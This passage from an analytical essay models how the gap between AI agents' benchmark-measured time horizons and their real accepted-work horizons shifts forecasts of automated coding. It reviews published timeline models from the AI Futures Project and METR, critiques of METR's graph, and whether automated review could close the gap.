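Now suppose the measured horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real one every five, as one way of fitting OpenAI's two time bands suggested. Two years multiply the measured horizon by about 100 and the real one by about 28. The ratio grows about 3.6 times, from seven to 26. The delay now depends on the target length X:

delay = D_real × log₂(R) + (D_real − D_measured) × log₂(X/h)

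Here h is today's measured horizon and R is today's ratio. The first part of the delay is 14 months for any target. The second part adds 1.4 months for every doubling between h and the target, so the total delay is 17 months for a target of one work month and 22 months for a target of one work year.

The bounded case assumes that T, the human task time per disqualifying defect, never improves. If β = 1, the measured horizon is 40 hours and the real one is 5.7 hours, then T is 10.2 hours. The real horizon then can't exceed 7.1 hours, less than one working day, however good agents become at passing tests.

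| Assumption | Horizon of a work month | Horizon of a work year |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Real horizon, ratio fixed at seven | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| Real horizon, doubling every five months | November 2028 | May 2030 |
| Real horizon, T fixed | Never | Never |

"Never" here means "not until T rises." The real horizon can't reach a work month until T is at least 241 hours, 24 times its present value. If T doubled once a year, that would take until mid-2031, and faster growth in the measured horizon would barely move that date earlier.

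### How published forecasts allow for the gap

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built its December 2025 model on METR's time horizons. The model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as an AI that a company would rather keep using for software engineering than keep all its human software engineers. Each forecaster chose the measured horizon that such an AI would need. A forecaster who thinks benchmark scores overstate agents' real-world ability can require a longer horizon. The size of that adjustment is a judgement, and it delays the forecast by a fixed amount.

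According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months at the group's new doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, 11 doublings short of a work year, so on a plain exponential trend the faster doubling brings the date forward by another 11 to 16 months. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

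The group's model, however, has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", that sets whether each doubling comes more easily than the last, so growth need not be a plain exponential. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It also changes how much a fixed ratio delays the forecast. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, a ratio of seven delays the work-year horizon by five months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and by 19 months if each takes 10% longer.

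In August 2026 the group shifted most of its weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Uplift describes actual work, so grading by tests alone can't inflate it directly, but engineers may overestimate their own speed-up. Anthropic's staff had estimated theirs at four times on average, and the trend in their answers implied that uplift minus one was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used his judgement to discount both figures, to two times and five months. If an automated coder means an uplift of 20 times, these discounts put it 21 months away instead of nine. It also matters here whether the error grows, because a steady overestimate only shifts the date, while one that grows from survey to survey distorts the trend.

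Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. From this they infer a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without it. Their methods give different dates:

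- mid-2028, from extrapolating staff's reports of uplift
- late 2027, from the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation
- February 2027, from the group's main model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up

The first two need no separate discount for the gap, since they don't start from a time horizon. For the first, though, the group warns that the self-reports may be too optimistic. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently brought a larger gain in uplift than earlier points did, which counts somewhat against a growing gap. But they infer this from the same speed-up estimate, and a company can get more uplift by running more agents or using them better, without any rise in T.

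The group allows for a slower trend in the original *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, a delay of less than a year at the start and about a year and a half at the end. But this multiplier compares actual progress with the scenario, not test scores with accepted work, so agents' code could still be unmergeable even if benchmark scores matched the scenario exactly.

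METR's simpler model leaves time horizons out. Its central quantity is f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

E is effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms), and E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can automate half the tasks. The speed v describes how readily better models turn into automated work. In the model, f is 25 to 50% in January 2026 and 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, which METR calls educated guesses. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 67 times as much effective compute if 1/v is 4.2, and 4.5 times as much if it is 1.5.

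In this model, f today is the level and v sets the trend. The model starts with effective compute growing about 13-fold a year (five times from algorithms and 2.6 times from computing power). If that growth continued, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years with the fastest v and 7.5 years with the slowest. Starting from 25% instead of 50% would add eight to 22 months. METR's own simulations, in which growth rates change, give a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. That date depends most on v and on how quickly further algorithmic improvements get harder to find.

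METR suggests v might be estimated from time horizons with "a correction factor" for real work, but doesn't give a value for it. A constant factor would change only the estimate of today's f. The estimate of v would change only if the factor grew or shrank as models improved.

### The case that a fixed error hardly matters

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues argued that even if their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would still be doing tasks of days or weeks within a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the seven-month doubling time they had measured, which is too short a delay to overturn a ten-year forecast. In January 2026, METR similarly said that the most important numbers to get right were the slope of the trend and the resulting date at which the horizon reaches one month.

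But forecasts now cover much shorter periods. In the example above, the measured horizon reaches a work month in seven months and the real one in 17 or 18, so the 10-month delay more than doubles the wait. A company that bases its hiring plans on the first date will make a serious mistake.

METR also expects errors that change with task length to have little effect on the doubling time, because its tasks span a range of about 10,000 to one. If such an error tripled over the full range, which is 13.3 doublings, METR would measure a true doubling time of 7.9 months as 7 months. If it tripled over the recent climb from one hour to 40, which is only 5.3 doublings, METR would measure a true doubling time of 5.1 months as 3.6. The argument therefore holds much better for the long-run trend than for the recent one, on which most current forecasts are based. METR acknowledges part of this problem.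 Its researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Doubts about the trend itself

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the horizons are not all wrong in the same way. Some tasks have public solutions that models may have memorized, which would raise scores unevenly. METR's contractors often worked outside their specialty, and Witkin argues that specialists would do the long tasks much faster but the very short ones at about the same speed. If so, the long tasks would be shorter than METR recorded, and the true doubling time would be longer.

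Some of Witkin's own evidence points the other way. METR watched recordings of its contractors and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, they spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If five minutes of every task are overhead, a ten-minute task really takes five, while an eight-hour task hardly changes. The gap between the two is then 6.6 doublings instead of 5.6, so the true trend is faster than measured. Witkin also expected honest error ranges for the human times to be enormous, but in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis that uncertainty had little effect on the doubling time. A bias in who did which tasks remains possible, and it is the more serious of Witkin's two complaints about the contractors.

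Training is harder to dismiss as a source of error. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the suite consists largely of the kinds of task that AI companies train on, such as cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, so progress on it may not carry over to other work. METR largely agrees about this problem. It says that companies can train on any automatically graded task, and that its own tasks would have to be more realistic than the companies' to avoid overestimating real performance. The measured trend could be accurate for tasks of this kind while T lags behind. Naam argues that the gap is widening, though the published data from inside the companies fit a steady gap about as well as a widening one.

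### Whether quality will catch up

A gap that grows with task length might also close over time. METR thinks better prompting could already get more of the agents' patches through review, and Cognition's FrontierCode turns maintainers' requirements into automatic checks, which companies could use to train models. A second model could review each solution before a person sees it.

One improvement of this kind helps only for a fixed time. If a reviewing model catches half the defects, T doubles once. For T to keep pace with a measured horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, with no other improvement, the share of defects the reviewer misses has to halve every 3.6 months. The reviewer would have to catch 90% of defects after one year and 99% after two. It is more plausible that the coding model and the reviewer improve together, but then the forecast depends on how fast models' judgement improves.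 Models did poorly on judgement in METR's November results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reviewing code is a narrower skill and closer to what models train on, so these results are only weak evidence about it.

Cotra suggests that agents might also get around a limited time horizon by dividing up long projects. A month-long software project usually splits into smaller jobs, so once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might manage projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

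Even if a project divides cleanly, someone has to catch the bad pieces. In the bounded case, a work-month project splits into 24 pieces of seven hours, and users would accept each piece about half the time. If nobody checks the pieces and defects are independent, the chance that all 24 are acceptable is about one in 17 million. With a reliable check after every piece, the agents would need about 48 attempts. Whether a fixed T limits large projects therefore depends mostly on how much work review takes.

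### The inputs that move the date most

Even a careful forecaster has already underestimated how fast the horizon doubles. In January 2026, Cotra started from a horizon of about five hours, assumed slightly fewer than two doublings a year, and made some allowance for possible acceleration. This gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100. A horizon of five hours in November 2025 that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 50 hours a year later. This is close to the work week that Faisal reports, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

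The next table changes one input at a time from the starting case, the fixed ratio of seven. In that case, the real horizon reaches a work month after about 18 months and a work year after about 30.

| Change | Effect on the work-month date | Effect on the work-year date |
|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon today 2.3 times higher or lower | 4 months earlier or later | 4 months earlier or later |
| Ratio of 2.5 or 20 instead of seven | 5 months earlier or later | 5 months earlier or later |
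| Real horizon doubles every five months, measured every 3.6 | 7 months later | 12 months later |
| Both double every seven months | 17 months later | 29 months later |
| T stays fixed | Never | Never |

An error in today's level shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the growth rate shifts dates more the further away the target is. Removing a ratio of seven would bring every date forward by 10 months. A real doubling time of five months instead of 3.6 would delay the date by 10 months for tasks of about 850 hours, or five work months, which is 7.2 doublings above today's real horizon. The size of the ratio matters more for tasks shorter than that, and its growth matters more for longer ones.
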